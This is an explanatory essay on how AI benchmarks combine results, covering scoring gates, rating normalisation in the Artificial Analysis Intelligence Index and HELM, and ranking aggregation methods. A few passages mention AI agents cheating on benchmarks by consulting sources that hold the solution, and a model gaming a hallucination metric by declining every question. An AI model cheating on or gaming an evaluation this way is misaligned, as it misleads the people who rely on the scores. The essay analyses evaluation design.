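In AutomationBench-AA's office tasks, breaking a guardrail reduces the score to zero. Code checks the guardrails, so a judge's opinion can't trigger this penalty. An agent that does nothing breaks no guardrails but still scores zero because it completes no objectives.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version of FrontierCode, a coding benchmark from the AI company Cognition. It had 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects, and project maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task. The maintainers sorted the grading criteria into blockers, which would stop them from accepting the code, and lesser matters such as style and readability. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Any other change earns a weighted score for the criteria it meets.

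This design checks for some of what METR's reviewers found missing from code that passed its tests. For example, one kind of check runs the agent's own tests on the original, broken code, where they should fail. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score, 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks.

Blockers can be strict. One task asked agents to send every warning in a program through a new function. Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and wrote the remaining lines directly to the same output. Users would have seen identical text, but the change failed a blocker because the lines could end up in different places if someone later modified the function. A maintainer might reasonably send that code back, but it got the same zero as code that doesn't work.

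To find faulty criteria, each task's author tries to pass with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution, and also writes a valid alternative to the original solution to see whether it fails. Later versions also check for cheating. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that an agent gets zero if it uses the internet unfairly, such as by consulting a source that contains the solution.

Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, a version of Harvey's legal benchmark run by Artificial Analysis, gives a task a score of zero if the agent's work contains a "material" hallucination, meaning an invented fact that would mislead a reader on a point of substance. To find hallucinations, a model compares each document the agent wrote with the case files and lists apparent falsehoods. A second check removes weak accusations from the list and rates how serious the rest are. If no hallucination is material, the score is the share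 of three judges who found that the work met every criterion.

Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* leaderboard gives these results, among others, for models at their highest effort setting:

| Model | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 95.5% | 0.62 | 13.1% |
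| Muse Spark 1.3 | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |

Muse Spark 1.3 met the most criteria of the four models but had the lowest final score. The hallucination gate probably had a large effect, though all-pass scoring can also change the order of models by itself. If hallucinations were spread randomly across tasks, about 19% of Muse Spark's tasks would have none, compared with 97% for Astra for Law. In practice they probably cluster, which would leave Muse Spark with more tasks without hallucinations.

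The gate also misses some serious errors. It covers facts about the case but not citations to statutes or earlier court decisions, so a memo that relies on an invented precedent could still get full marks if the rubric didn't catch it.

### When a gate makes sense

Using a gate assumes that nothing else in the work can make up for a particular failure. That is easy to defend for an agent that does the paperwork for a widow's account correctly but emails her details to another customer. It is also reasonable for FrontierCode, because a maintainer has to decide whether to accept a change, and good style doesn't make a change acceptable if it breaks the program.

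The case for Harvey LAB-AA's gate is less complete. Artificial Analysis added it after Harvey's studies found that hallucinations were a primary factor in which of two otherwise thorough responses legal professionals preferred. This shows that hallucinations deserve a heavy penalty, but not that a single one makes a memo worthless. A better test would be to ask lawyers whether they would still use the memo after correcting the false statement, and how long the correction would take.

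A correctness gate would work poorly for Arena. If each claim in a chat response has an 87% chance of being true, and errors are independent, about half of five-claim responses will contain at least one false claim. A gate that disqualified them all would reject many answers that users found helpful, often over a minor detail.

The checker must also be able to measure the condition reliably, since a gate magnifies the effect of mistaken verdicts just as all-pass scoring does. Suppose a report passes exactly eight checks, and the checker wrongly rejects one of them. The report loses 0.05 under the equal-weight sum, but its entire score under the gate.

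Even with a perfect checker, a gate discards information. Report X gets zero for six correct facts, the same as for none, so the bank couldn't see a model improve from two correct facts to seven. In the example, facts beyond the eighth don't count either. A gate discards the most information when most work fails. If AA-Briefcase had judged presentation only on tasks where a model met every criterion, Fable 5's presentation score would have been based on about three tasks.

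Evaluators can recover much of this information by publishing the underlying scores along with the gated result. FrontierCode reports the share of changes that clear every blocker alongside the weighted score. Harvey LAB-AA reports how often work would pass if it could miss one or two criteria, which separates near misses from complete failures. The bank could reject any letter that doesn't name the right documents, then report how many of each model's letters it rejected and how those letters scored on everything else.

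## Averaging different metrics into one score

The bank still has to combine each model's accuracy on interest calculations with its preference rating on letters. The simplest way is to convert both scores to a common range (normalisation) and average them.

Suppose Model A gets 80% of the calculations right and has a rating of 1100 for its letters, while Model B gets 70% right and has a rating of 1250. Accuracy already runs from 0, with every answer wrong, to 1, with every answer right. A rating has no lowest or highest possible value, so the bank has to choose which ratings count as 0 and 1. If it chooses 500 and 2500, the letters score:

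A: (1100 − 500) / 2000 = 0.300

B: (1250 − 500) / 2000 = 0.375

With equal weights, A leads B by 0.550 to 0.538. If the bank chooses 500 and 1500 instead, A's letters score 0.600 and B's score 0.750, so B leads by 0.725 to 0.700 even though the models haven't changed.

Which model scores higher depends on the width of the rating range. One percentage point of accuracy counts as much as 20 rating points with the wider range and 10 with the narrower one. B is 10 percentage points behind on accuracy and 150 rating points ahead, so A leads if the range is wider than 1500 points and B leads if it is narrower. Shifting the range without changing its width doesn't affect the order, because it raises or lowers both models' scores equally, as long as neither rating falls outside the range.

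Averaging two metrics this way treats a point on one as worth a fixed amount on the other. The right amount depends on what the bank needs, so the bank can't work it out from the scores alone. A gap of 150 points means that B's letters would win about 70% of comparisons with A's. The bank can judge whether that is worth ten more wrong calculations in every hundred much more easily than it can judge whether a range should end at 1500 or 2500.

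### Metrics that already share a range

The same difficulty arises when every metric runs from 0 to 1. Several of the HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) leaderboards from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models rank models by a plain average. *HELM Arabic* (2025), for example, averages seven tests of Arabic, one of which uses a model to grade open-ended answers. An earlier leaderboard for long documents averages five tests with very different metrics. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among that leaderboard's eleven models.

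| Test | Metric | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a question from one passage | Match with reference answer | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| Answer a question from several passages | Match with reference answer | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Multiple-choice questions on a novel | Exact match | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Summarize a novel | Word overlap with a reference summary | 0.110 | 0.176 |
| Find one of several similar texts | Similarity to the right text | 0.099 | 0.256 |

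Each of the five tests has equal weight, but the summary scores had little effect on the averages. The gap between the best and worst summary scores changes a model's average by only 0.013, compared with 0.07 for the questions about several passages. Llama 4 Scout had the best summary score but came eighth overall. No model is likely to score near 1 on the summary metric, because a summary can be excellent without repeating the reference's wording.

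### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis combines nine evaluations into its Intelligence Index, which runs from 0 to 100. The current version in early December 2026 is 5.0.1, released in November. The index has four categories, each weighted 25%. The last column below shows how much a model must improve on each component to gain one index point.

| Category | Evaluation | What the score measures | Weight | Worth one index point |
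|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Rating for long office projects | 15% | 133 rating points |
| | AutomationBench-AA | Office objectives completed, with a gate | 5% | 20 percentage points |
| | GDP.pdf | Answers about long documents that meet every criterion | 5% | 20 percentage points |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Rubric score for code changes, with a gate | 15% | 6.7 percentage points |
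| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Command-line tasks that pass every test | 10% | 10 percentage points |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Research tasks that pass every test | 15% | 6.7 percentage points |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | Research-level physics problems solved | 10% | 10 percentage points |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Accuracy on factual questions | 10% | 10 percentage points |
| | | 100% minus the hallucination rate | 5% | 20 percentage points |
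| | HLE-Diamond | Difficult exam questions answered correctly | 10% | 10 percentage points |

Eight of the evaluations produce percentages. AA-Briefcase produces a rating, fitted to a mixture of rubric results and judged comparisons, so it needs a conversion:

Briefcase score = clamp((rating − 500) / 2000)

"Clamp" means that values below 0 become 0 and values above 1 become 1. An extra 100 rating points raise the converted score by 0.05, which adds 0.75 points to the index at a 15% weight. If Artificial Analysis halved the range to 1000, the same 100 rating points would add 1.5 index points, the same effect as doubling the weight.

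A model could also gain 0.75 index points by answering 75 more of the 1,000 questions in HLE-Diamond, or by solving three more of CritPt's 40 physics problems. Either improvement raises the index as much as a gain of 100 rating points on office work. These improvements may well differ in difficulty, and a bank would probably value the office work more than the physics.

The range leaves plenty of room at both ends. On the usual Elo scale, a model rated 500, the bottom of the range, would win about 5% of matches against GPT-5.5 at medium effort, which is rated 1000. When version 5 came out in October, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a top rating of 1812, for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which converts to 0.656. A model rated 2500, the top of the range, would beat Sonnet 5.5 about 98% of the time. The wide range keeps strong models well below the maximum score, but it also makes the differences between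 their scores small. The 30 rating points between first and third place in early December come to about 0.2 index points.

Evaluators can also widen the gaps between accuracy scores by choosing which questions to include, even though accuracy has a natural zero and ceiling. CritPt v2 has 70 problems. Artificial Analysis dropped the 30 that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts, and uses only the other 40 in its index. At the launch of version 5, GPT-6 Astra solved 72% of these 40 and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 61%, a gap of 11 percentage points. If both models would also solve all 30 easier problems, the gap on the full set would be 6.3 points. In that case, removing the easier problems increases the lead's contribution to the index from 0.6 to 1.1 points. The two models were only one point apart on the overall index, with Opus 5.5 at 58 and GPT-6 Astra at 57.

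Even when a metric has a natural zero, a model can score above zero without answering any questions. A model that declined every question in AA-Omniscience would get the full 5 index points for avoiding hallucinations.

### Anchoring and freezing the rating

Artificial Analysis anchors the Briefcase ratings by fixing GPT-5.5 (medium) at 1000, which keeps older models' ratings from falling when strong new models are released. They would fall if it kept the average of all models at 1000 instead. If a few releases lowered the older ratings by 100 points, each of those models would lose 0.75 index points while producing exactly the same work.

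Ratings can still change with an anchor, because each new model brings new comparisons and the next fit may change the gaps between old models. Artificial Analysis therefore freezes the rating it uses in the index when it adds a model, so that a model's index score doesn't change just because a competitor came out.

Because the frozen Briefcase rating stays the same while the one on a model's own page can change later, readers can't always reproduce the official total from the published scores (Raschka, 2026).

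Freezing also means that two models in the same index may have ratings from different fits. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the models that judge its comparisons, and soon after it switched to Crowd-BT, which allows for unreliable judges. If it kept a rating frozen through such a change, part of the gap between an older and a newer model could come from the change in method. The firm sometimes refreshes frozen ratings. Earlier that year, it updated those from GDPval-AA, then part of the index, after a revision to deal with rare software failures.

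The models stayed in largely the same order after the switch to Crowd-BT. That is reassuring for a ranking but less so for an average, which also depends on the gaps between scores. In the earlier example, Crowd-BT widened a lead from 154 points to 200, which would raise the lead's contribution to the index from about 1.2 points to 1.5.

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) used benchmark scores to place models on a scale of capability, then estimated how fast the price of a given capability was falling. Leaving out benchmarks flagged for contamination, where models may have seen the questions in training, barely changed the order of the models but did change the distances between them. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.998, yet the estimated price trend moved by 0.49 log points a year, about two thirds of the main estimate of 0.73.

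### Other conversions

Instead of choosing a fixed range, the bank could use the models' own results. Min–max scaling gives 0 to the lowest score on each slice and 1 to the highest:

min–max score = (score − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

With only A and B in the comparison, each gets 1 on one slice and 0 on the other, so they tie. Adding a third model can break the tie. If Model C has 75% accuracy and a rating of 600, A beats B 0.885 to 0.500. If C has 20% accuracy and a rating of 1200, B beats A 0.917 to 0.500. C finishes last both times, but its scores determine whether A or B wins because they set the range on one of the slices.

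Min–max scaling gives the summarization test in CRFM's long-document leaderboard, which has little effect on the plain average, as much influence as the other tests. In the published results, scaling moves Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite ahead of Amazon Nova Premier, which had a slightly higher plain average. It is debatable whether the new ranking is better, because a difference of 0.066 in word overlap now counts as much as a difference of 0.25 in exact matches, and each test had only 100 prompts.

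Standard scores measure how far a model is from the average, in units of the spread between models:

standard score = (score − mean) / standard deviation

They also depend on the group. The two versions of C again produce opposite winners, although in a large group one unusual model would matter less than under min–max scaling. A bigger problem arises when the models hardly differ on a slice. If every model gets between 97% and 98% of the calculations right, a difference that may be luck counts as much as a large difference in the letters.

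The third option is to turn each rating into an expected win rate against a fixed opponent, such as letters written by the bank's own staff. The win rate has a natural minimum and maximum, is easy to interpret, and doesn't depend on which other models the bank tests. If the staff's letters have a rating of 1000, A would win 64% of comparisons with them and B would win 81%, so B leads overall by 0.754 to 0.720. If the opponent instead has a rating of 1600, A would win 5% and B 12%, so A leads by 0.427 to 0.409.

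| Conversion | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed range, 500 to 2500 | 0.550 | 0.538 |
| Fixed range, 500 to 1500 | 0.700 | 0.725 |
| Min–max, C has 75% and 600 | 0.885 | 0.500 |
| Min–max, C has 20% and 1200 | 0.500 | 0.917 |
| Win rate against an opponent at 1000 | 0.720 | 0.754 |
| Win rate against an opponent at 1600 | 0.427 | 0.409 |

Two models have almost the same win rate when both are far better or far worse than the opponent, as with the human baseline in GDPval. Against GPT-5.5, rated 1000, the first- and third-placed models on AA-Briefcase would both win about 99% of the time. Switching to a stronger opponent would change every model's score.

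Of these methods, the win rate seems the easiest for the bank to defend, provided the bank cares about the opponent. A model would replace the staff's letters, so managers can use a 64% win rate against those letters to compare the model with what they have now. They can't do that with a score of 0.300 based on a range from 500 to 2500. They would still have to decide how much accuracy a percentage point of wins is worth.

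### HELM's change of method

HELM has used two different answers to this problem. Liang, Mai and colleagues, in *HELM Lite*, described a set of tests that included multiple-choice questions, short answers and translations, each with its own metric. They considered a plain average, which is easy to understand and means something for a single model, but called averaging different metrics "dubious semantically". They reported the mean win rate instead. For each test, this is the share of the other models that a model outscores, averaged over all the tests. (These are wins on test scores, so no judge compares the responses.)

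A mean win rate needs no conversion between units because it depends only on which score is higher. Liang and colleagues acknowledged that nobody can interpret the number without knowing which other models were in the comparison.

In March 2025, Stanford CRFM went back to an average for a new leaderboard, HELM Capabilities. It tested 22 models on MMLU-Pro, GPQA, a set of competition mathematics problems, a set of instructions that a program can check, and the chat benchmark WildBench. The first four produce accuracies. On WildBench, three model judges used a checklist to mark each response from 1 to 10, and CRFM rescaled the marks:

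rescaled score = (mark − 1) / 9

One extra mark from the judges is therefore worth about 11 percentage points of accuracy on another test.

CRFM said it made the change because a mean win rate depends on which models are compared and is sensitive to small score differences that reverse the order of two models. Although both are good reasons, neither addresses the older objection that different kinds of metrics have no common unit. But that objection had become weaker, because four of the five metrics were now accuracies.

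CRFM also made the conversion easier by using WildBench's marks instead of its pairwise-comparison metric. The marks run from 1 to 10, so CRFM didn't have to choose a range. But judges may not use the whole scale. If they give nearly every response a mark between 6 and 9, WildBench can move the average by only a third of its nominal weight.

Under HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, which took effect on June 1, 2026, volunteers keep the code and existing leaderboards available but don't add new evaluations.

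### For and against a single average

A single score lets a buyer shortlist from a hundred models without studying nine results for each, and anyone can recalculate it with a spreadsheet. Averaging scores preserves the size of a model's lead, which rankings discard, and limits the effect of an unlucky result on one small test. If the ranges are fixed and the ratings frozen, adding a new model doesn't change the other models' scores. Raschka sensibly uses the index as a broad check on a model release, and warns that a difference in scores can't show which design choice caused it.

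An average doesn't show which tasks a model is good at. In Raschka's data from early November, Mistral Large 4 has a total of 26.0, but its category scores range from 13.0 in science to 40.6 in knowledge work. When version 5 of the index launched, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest total, but it led only three of the nine evaluations, and five other models led the rest. A bank that used the total to choose a model for office work would have picked Opus 5.5, although Sonnet 5.5 had the higher Briefcase rating.

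Weights that suit one user can be wrong for another. Artificial Analysis publishes separate indexes for several professions, with weights based on how often each capability comes up in the work. AA-Briefcase makes up 15% of the engineering index and 30% of the finance and accounting index. Avoiding hallucinations counts for 5% of the main index but 15% of the finance index, which better suits a bank writing to customers about their money.

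The average is also unstable over time because the tests behind it change. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) said it had held back updates to keep the index stable during major model launches, but that progress had become too fast to wait. The index went through eight versions between June and November. Each update can be sensible, but scores from different versions aren't comparable.

In August, Artificial Analysis reported that Claude Opus 5 led version 4.1.1 of its index with a score of 63. Two months later, the newer Claude Opus 5.5 led version 5 with 58. Between versions 4.3 and 5, the best open model's gap to the leader grew from 3 points to 12, and the gap between GPT-6.1 Sol's scores at its lowest and highest effort settings grew from 10 points to 20. A reader who assumed that a point represents the same amount of intelligence in every version would misread both the lower top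 score and the wider gaps.

Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index with version 5 to track models over time on one continuous scale. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* also combines many benchmarks into one scale for this purpose. Zhu's capability scale estimates each model's ability from its pattern of results across benchmarks, so models don't all have to take the same tests. This reduces the need to choose weights by hand, but it assumes that one underlying ability explains most of the results. That may be reasonable for tracking general progress. It would serve the bank badly if the model that calculates best also writes the coldest letters, because a single ability score can't show both.

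## Combining rankings instead of scores

An average of accuracy and ratings depends on how many rating points the bank treats as equal to one point of accuracy. The bank can avoid choosing that number by using each slice only to rank the models and then combining the rankings like ballots in an election, with the slices as voters and the models as candidates. The range for converting ratings determined whether Model A or Model B had the higher average, but it can't change which of them ranks higher on letters, so it can't change the combined ranking.

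*What are the best systems?* (Colombo, Noiry and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three systems and six tasks, where lower scores are better. System A has the best total even though it comes last on three tasks. One task has scores between 10 and 15, while no score on the others is above 5, so that task largely decides the total. Adding up each system's ranks instead of its scores puts System C first.

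There are many ways to combine rankings from different slices. Under pairwise majority, one model ranks above another if it does better on more of the slices. The Borda count gives a model one point for every model it beats on each slice and adds up the points. HELM's former mean win rate produces the same order as the Borda count when there are no ties. Plurality counts only first places. Colombo and colleagues look for the Kemeny consensus, which is the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the slices' rankings, totaled across all slices. It is hard to compute exactly, so they approximate it with the Borda count.

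Combining rankings would mean choosing a voting rule for the bank instead of a range for its ratings, and the choice of rule affects the results. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) offers eight voting rules and applies several of them to GLUE, an older set of language tasks with 30 systems on its leaderboard. Depending on the rule, the human baseline ranked up to 13 places higher than it did by average score. Plurality left 25 systems tied with at least one other, while the Borda count produced no ties.

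### What rankings leave out

Suppose Model D beats Model E by 91% to 90% on calculations and by 81% to 80% on factual questions, but E beats D by 90% to 50% on filling in forms. Pairwise majority ranks D first because it wins two of the three slices, while averaging the scores ranks E first, by 87% to 74%. A ranking gives a one-point lead the same weight as a forty-point lead, even though one point on a slice of 100 prompts is a single answer and may be luck.

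Ghosh, Dziadzio and colleagues (2024), in *ONEBench to Test Them All*, accept this loss because they think rankings are more reliable than scores. They cite evidence that accuracy shifts from one test set to another while the order of the models stays much the same. The argument is good when the models are far apart, but models with similar accuracy are the most likely to change order on a new test.

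Some ranking rules are also harder to manipulate than average scores. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated the number of tasks whose test data a developer would have to train on to put its model first, assuming that the model would then lead on those tasks. On a leaderboard with 24 tasks and 4,507 models, the median was 22 tasks under the mean win rate and 13 under the average score. But it was only 12 under pairwise majority, which also uses rankings, so using rankings isn't enough to make manipulation harder.

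The bank could also count each prompt as one vote, but correct-or-incorrect results would produce many ties. Models A and B have accuracies of 80% and 70% on the calculations. If their errors are independent, A would win 24 of 100 votes and B 14, with 62 ties. On 100 letters, B's lead of 150 rating points would win it about 70 votes to A's 30. B would therefore win overall by about 84 votes to 54. The letters have more influence because they produce 100 decisive votes, while the calculations produce only 38. If each slice had one vote instead, A and B would tie.

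### Arrow's theorem for benchmarks

In 1950 Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can meet a short list of reasonable conditions in every election. For a benchmark, the conditions are:

- The rule gives a complete and consistent order of the models, whatever rankings the metrics produce.
- If one model beats another on every metric, it also ranks higher overall.
- No single metric always decides the order.
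- The order of two models depends only on how each metric orders those two, and not on where any other model ranks.

With at least three models and two metrics, no rule that uses only rankings can meet all four. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to an average of scores, which also uses the size of the gaps between them. If the ranges are fixed, adding a model can't reverse the order of two others under the average. When Rofin and colleagues added GLUE systems one at a time, they saw no reversals under the average and about eight per run under the Borda count. The bank can therefore get around the theorem by averaging, but it would have to choose a conversion between accuracy and ratings, which it wanted to avoid.

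*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) looked for these problems in HELM's published results on the 57 subjects of MMLU. The table shows how three models ranked on formal logic. Shorter times and answers count as better.

| Place | Accuracy | Time | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4 (65%) | Qwen1.5 (0.32 seconds) | GPT-3.5 (1.00 bytes) |
| 2 | Qwen1.5 (49%) | GPT-3.5 (0.41 seconds) | GPT-4 (1.17 bytes) |
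| 3 | GPT-3.5 (40%) | GPT-4 (0.49 seconds) | Qwen1.5 (2.00 bytes) |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length. Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time. GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. These majority results form a cycle, so no ranking agrees with all three comparisons. Averaging the ranks produces a tie, since every model has one first, one second and one third place. The sizes of the gaps would help, since GPT-4 is 25 percentage points more accurate than GPT-3.5, while its answers are longer by only a fraction of one character.

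Gordienko and colleagues searched combinations of three metrics from a list of six, and in 51 of the 57 subjects they found at least one combination on which three models formed a cycle. Cycles are easy to find this way, but the count doesn't measure how often a particular choice of models and metrics leads to one. When the researchers used accuracy, time and length to rank 83 different sets of models on every subject, pairwise majority gave a consistent ranking in 81% of cases.

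Average ranks always give an order, but that order can depend on which other models are present. For each subject, Gordienko and colleagues ranked the 15 most accurate models by their average place on accuracy, time and length, then added one more model. In 44 of the 57 subjects, an addition reversed the order of some of the original 15. On high school world history, adding a version of Llama 2 moved Claude 3 Opus from third to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama 2 was less accurate than all 15, but it was faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5, so it lowered Claude 3 Opus's place on time but not GPT-3.5's.

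### When the metrics fit together

Arrow's theorem assumes that a rule must work for every possible combination of rankings, but the metrics in a real benchmark may never produce the combinations that cause problems. For example, the rankings may be single-peaked, which means the models can be arranged in a line so that each metric has one best model, and other models rank lower on that metric the further they are from its best model in either direction. The line might run from small models to large ones, with speed highest at the small end and accuracy highest near the large end.

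The same study gives an example from MMLU's questions on human aging. A newer version of GPT-4 was the most accurate, GPT-3.5 was the fastest, and an older version of GPT-4 gave the shortest answers. The three rankings are single-peaked if the models are ordered with the older GPT-4 in the middle. The older GPT-4 came second on accuracy and speed, and it beat each of the other two models on two of the three metrics, so pairwise majority ranks it first.

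With three models, the one in the middle can't come last on any single-peaked metric. In the formal logic example, each model comes last on one metric, so no arrangement of the models makes every metric single-peaked. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority results can't form a cycle if all the rankings are single-peaked and there is an odd number of them. Pairwise majority compares only two models at a time, so adding another model can't reverse the result between them.

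Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and metrics. In 41% of the combinations, the rankings were single-peaked on all 57 subjects. The share was 99% when all the metrics measured accuracy and 33% when they included time or length. The accuracy metrics were four versions of exact matching that differed mainly in how much extra text they allowed, so their rankings had little room to differ.

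Single-peaked rankings also became rarer as the number of models grew. When three metrics were used, they occurred in 93% of the individual tests with three models and 23% of those with nine. Even random rankings of three models would be single-peaked 78% of the time.

None of these metrics was a preference score, so the study doesn't show how often the bank's accuracy scores on calculations and ratings on letters would be compatible. With only those two slices, the bank would get ties rather than cycles, but adding a third could create a cycle.

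If there is no consistent ranking, Gordienko and colleagues recommend checking whether one model beats every other. If none does, the evaluator can choose from a shortlist, the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. They tried this on 80 datasets from OpenML, a collection of machine-learning tests. Forty gave a full ranking, another 21 gave a clear winner, and 18 of the remaining 19 gave a shortlist that left out at least one model. The bank might find a shortlist of three models more useful than a forced ranking of twenty.

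### ONEBench and the Plackett–Luce model

ONEBench treats each prompt as a voter that ranks the models that attempted it. Ghosh and colleagues derive these rankings from correct or incorrect answers, numerical scores such as word overlap with a reference, or pairwise preferences, depending on the prompt. They combine the rankings by fitting a Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to longer rankings.

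The Plackett–Luce model gives each model a positive strength, γ. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the chance that a model takes the next place is its share of the total strength still available. For three models:

P(A first, B second, C third) = γ_A / (γ_A + γ_B + γ_C) × γ_B / (γ_B + γ_C)

If models A, B and C have strengths 4, 2 and 1, A comes first with probability 4/7 and B then beats C with probability 2/3, so the ranking A, B, C has a probability of about 38%. A computer looks for the strengths that make all the observed rankings most probable. The models don't all need to attempt the same prompts, as long as comparisons connect them, directly or through other models.

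Ghosh and colleagues compared the resulting order with the official order on two leaderboards for language models and two for models that also take images. The table gives Kendall's τ for ONEBench and three other methods.

| Leaderboard | ONEBench | Arena's method | Borda count | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| VHELM (images) | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
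| LMMs-Eval (images) | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.33 |

The method still worked well after the researchers removed 95% of the data, which could make evaluation up to 20 times cheaper.

However, the test's "ground truth" was the average score after min–max scaling of the numerical metrics. Ghosh and colleagues call this average suboptimal and propose to replace it with their own method, but say that no other ground truth exists for real data. The high correlations are good evidence that ONEBench can reproduce an average with few resources, but they can't show that its ranking is better than the average. The 0.64 on LMMs-Eval could reflect a fault in either one. The four leaderboards also don't include Arena's votes, so the test doesn't cover combining correctness with preferences.

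Ghosh and colleagues also write that Plackett–Luce satisfies the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the usual name for Arrow's last condition. But the result they cite, by Duncan Luce, concerns a different condition. Luce's condition is an assumption about how results arise. If the strengths of A and B are 4 and 2, the odds that A finishes ahead of B are two to one, whichever other models are in the ranking. Arrow's condition concerns how a rule turns results into a ranking. Plackett–Luce can violate it because it estimates the strengths from data, and adding a third model can change the estimates enough to reverse the order of two others.

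Suppose Model A wins 52 of 100 comparisons with Model B, so A ranks first. The bank then adds Model C. B beats C in 90 of 100 comparisons, and A beats C in only 60. B now has 138 total wins and A has 112. Bradley–Terry, which is Plackett–Luce with two models at a time, ranks models by total wins when every pair has been compared equally often, so B moves ahead of A even though the results between A and B haven't changed.

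The ranking in the same example also violates pairwise majority, since A beat both of the others but came second. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that Plackett–Luce can do this. The reversal can be reasonable if a single strength per model explains all the results, because C's results are then real evidence about A and B. It is misleading if A is simply bad at the kind of prompt on which it was compared with C.

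### One ability for answers and votes

Another approach assumes that a single hidden ability explains both correct answers and preferences. Let θ be a model's ability and b the difficulty of a question:

P(A answers correctly) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_A − b)))

P(A's response beats B's) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_A − θ_B)))

The formula for correct answers comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who took different tests. The formula for preferences is Bradley–Terry with a different unit. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best explain all the data together. Unlike a vote, this method uses the size of each lead, and it doesn't require the bank to choose a range for the ratings.

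Fitting a single ability to each model is a problem when the slices disagree. Suppose Models A and B each attempt 1,000 equally difficult calculations and get 800 and 700 right, while B wins 70% of the bank's 250 letter comparisons. The best fit gives the models the same ability. That predicts 750 correct calculations each, 50 fewer than A got and 50 more than B got. It also predicts 125 letter wins each, but B won 175, 50 more than predicted, so each model's errors on the two slices cancel exactly.

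A comes first if there are fewer than 250 comparisons, and B comes first if there are more. Collecting more votes therefore changes the winner, when it should only make the result more precise. The bank might have far more votes than calculations only because votes were easier to collect.

Giving each kind of data a weight doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) estimate a single ability for each model from both pairwise comparisons and numerical marks from MT-Bench, while correcting for several of the judge's biases. They raise the likelihood of the comparisons to the power ω and that of the marks to the power 1 − ω, and set ω to 0.5. But each likelihood is a product over all the data of its kind, so equal powers give every judgment equal weight, and the kind with more data still has more influence.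 Both kinds of data came from GPT-4, so the study doesn't combine correctness with preference. Katoch and colleagues note that a single ability is only an approximation for models that do varied tasks.

In *DualEval*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) combine answer keys with preferences. They tested 18 models on coding, mathematics and other knowledge, with as many open-ended prompts as questions with answer keys in each field. A reward model trained on more than five million human preferences supplied the preference scores. They predict the preference between two models from the difference in their chances of success on the prompt. Each question also has a sharpness, which controls how strongly it separates able models from weak ones. They average the errors within each kind of data and give both averages a weight of 1, so the kind with more data doesn't count for more.

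The table shows Spearman correlations between the joint ranking and the rankings from each kind of data alone.

| Field | Answer keys with preferences | Joint ranking with answer keys | Joint ranking with preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Mathematics | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| Other knowledge | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

In mathematics, the joint ranking is nearly the same as the ranking from answer keys. On other knowledge, it is closer to the ranking from preferences. Both joint rankings gave the two sources equal weight, so equal weight didn't mean equal influence. Li and colleagues correctly describe the joint rankings as more balanced than rankings from one source, but agreement with both sources can't establish that a compromise is right for a particular user.

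They also replaced their reward model with a public one that agreed less with people. The old and new joint rankings were nearly the same, with correlations of 0.96 in coding and 0.99 in mathematics. This is reassuring if the preference data are poor, but it also suggests that preferences had little influence on the joint ranking in mathematics, and they should count for a bank where clear explanations matter.

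The bank could give each model one ability for calculations and another for letters. These abilities would then fit both slices, and extra votes would only make the estimate of letter ability more precise. But every model would have two numbers again, and the bank would need weights to combine them into one.

### Sharing data between slices

Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *Polyrating*, take a middle course. Each model has a base rating and an adjustment for each task:

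rating on a task = base rating + adjustment for that task

The fit penalizes large adjustments, so a model's rating for a task stays close to its base rating until the model has enough votes on that task. In the reported results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a base rating of 1286, with 44 points added for coding and 19 subtracted for Chinese.

Dekoninck and colleagues turn questions with answer keys into synthetic matches between models, with no preference if both models are right or both are wrong. On easy questions, most models have similar win rates because even weak ones answer correctly. They therefore add a factor that spreads the win rates apart, and choose its value so that the combined ratings predict human votes well.

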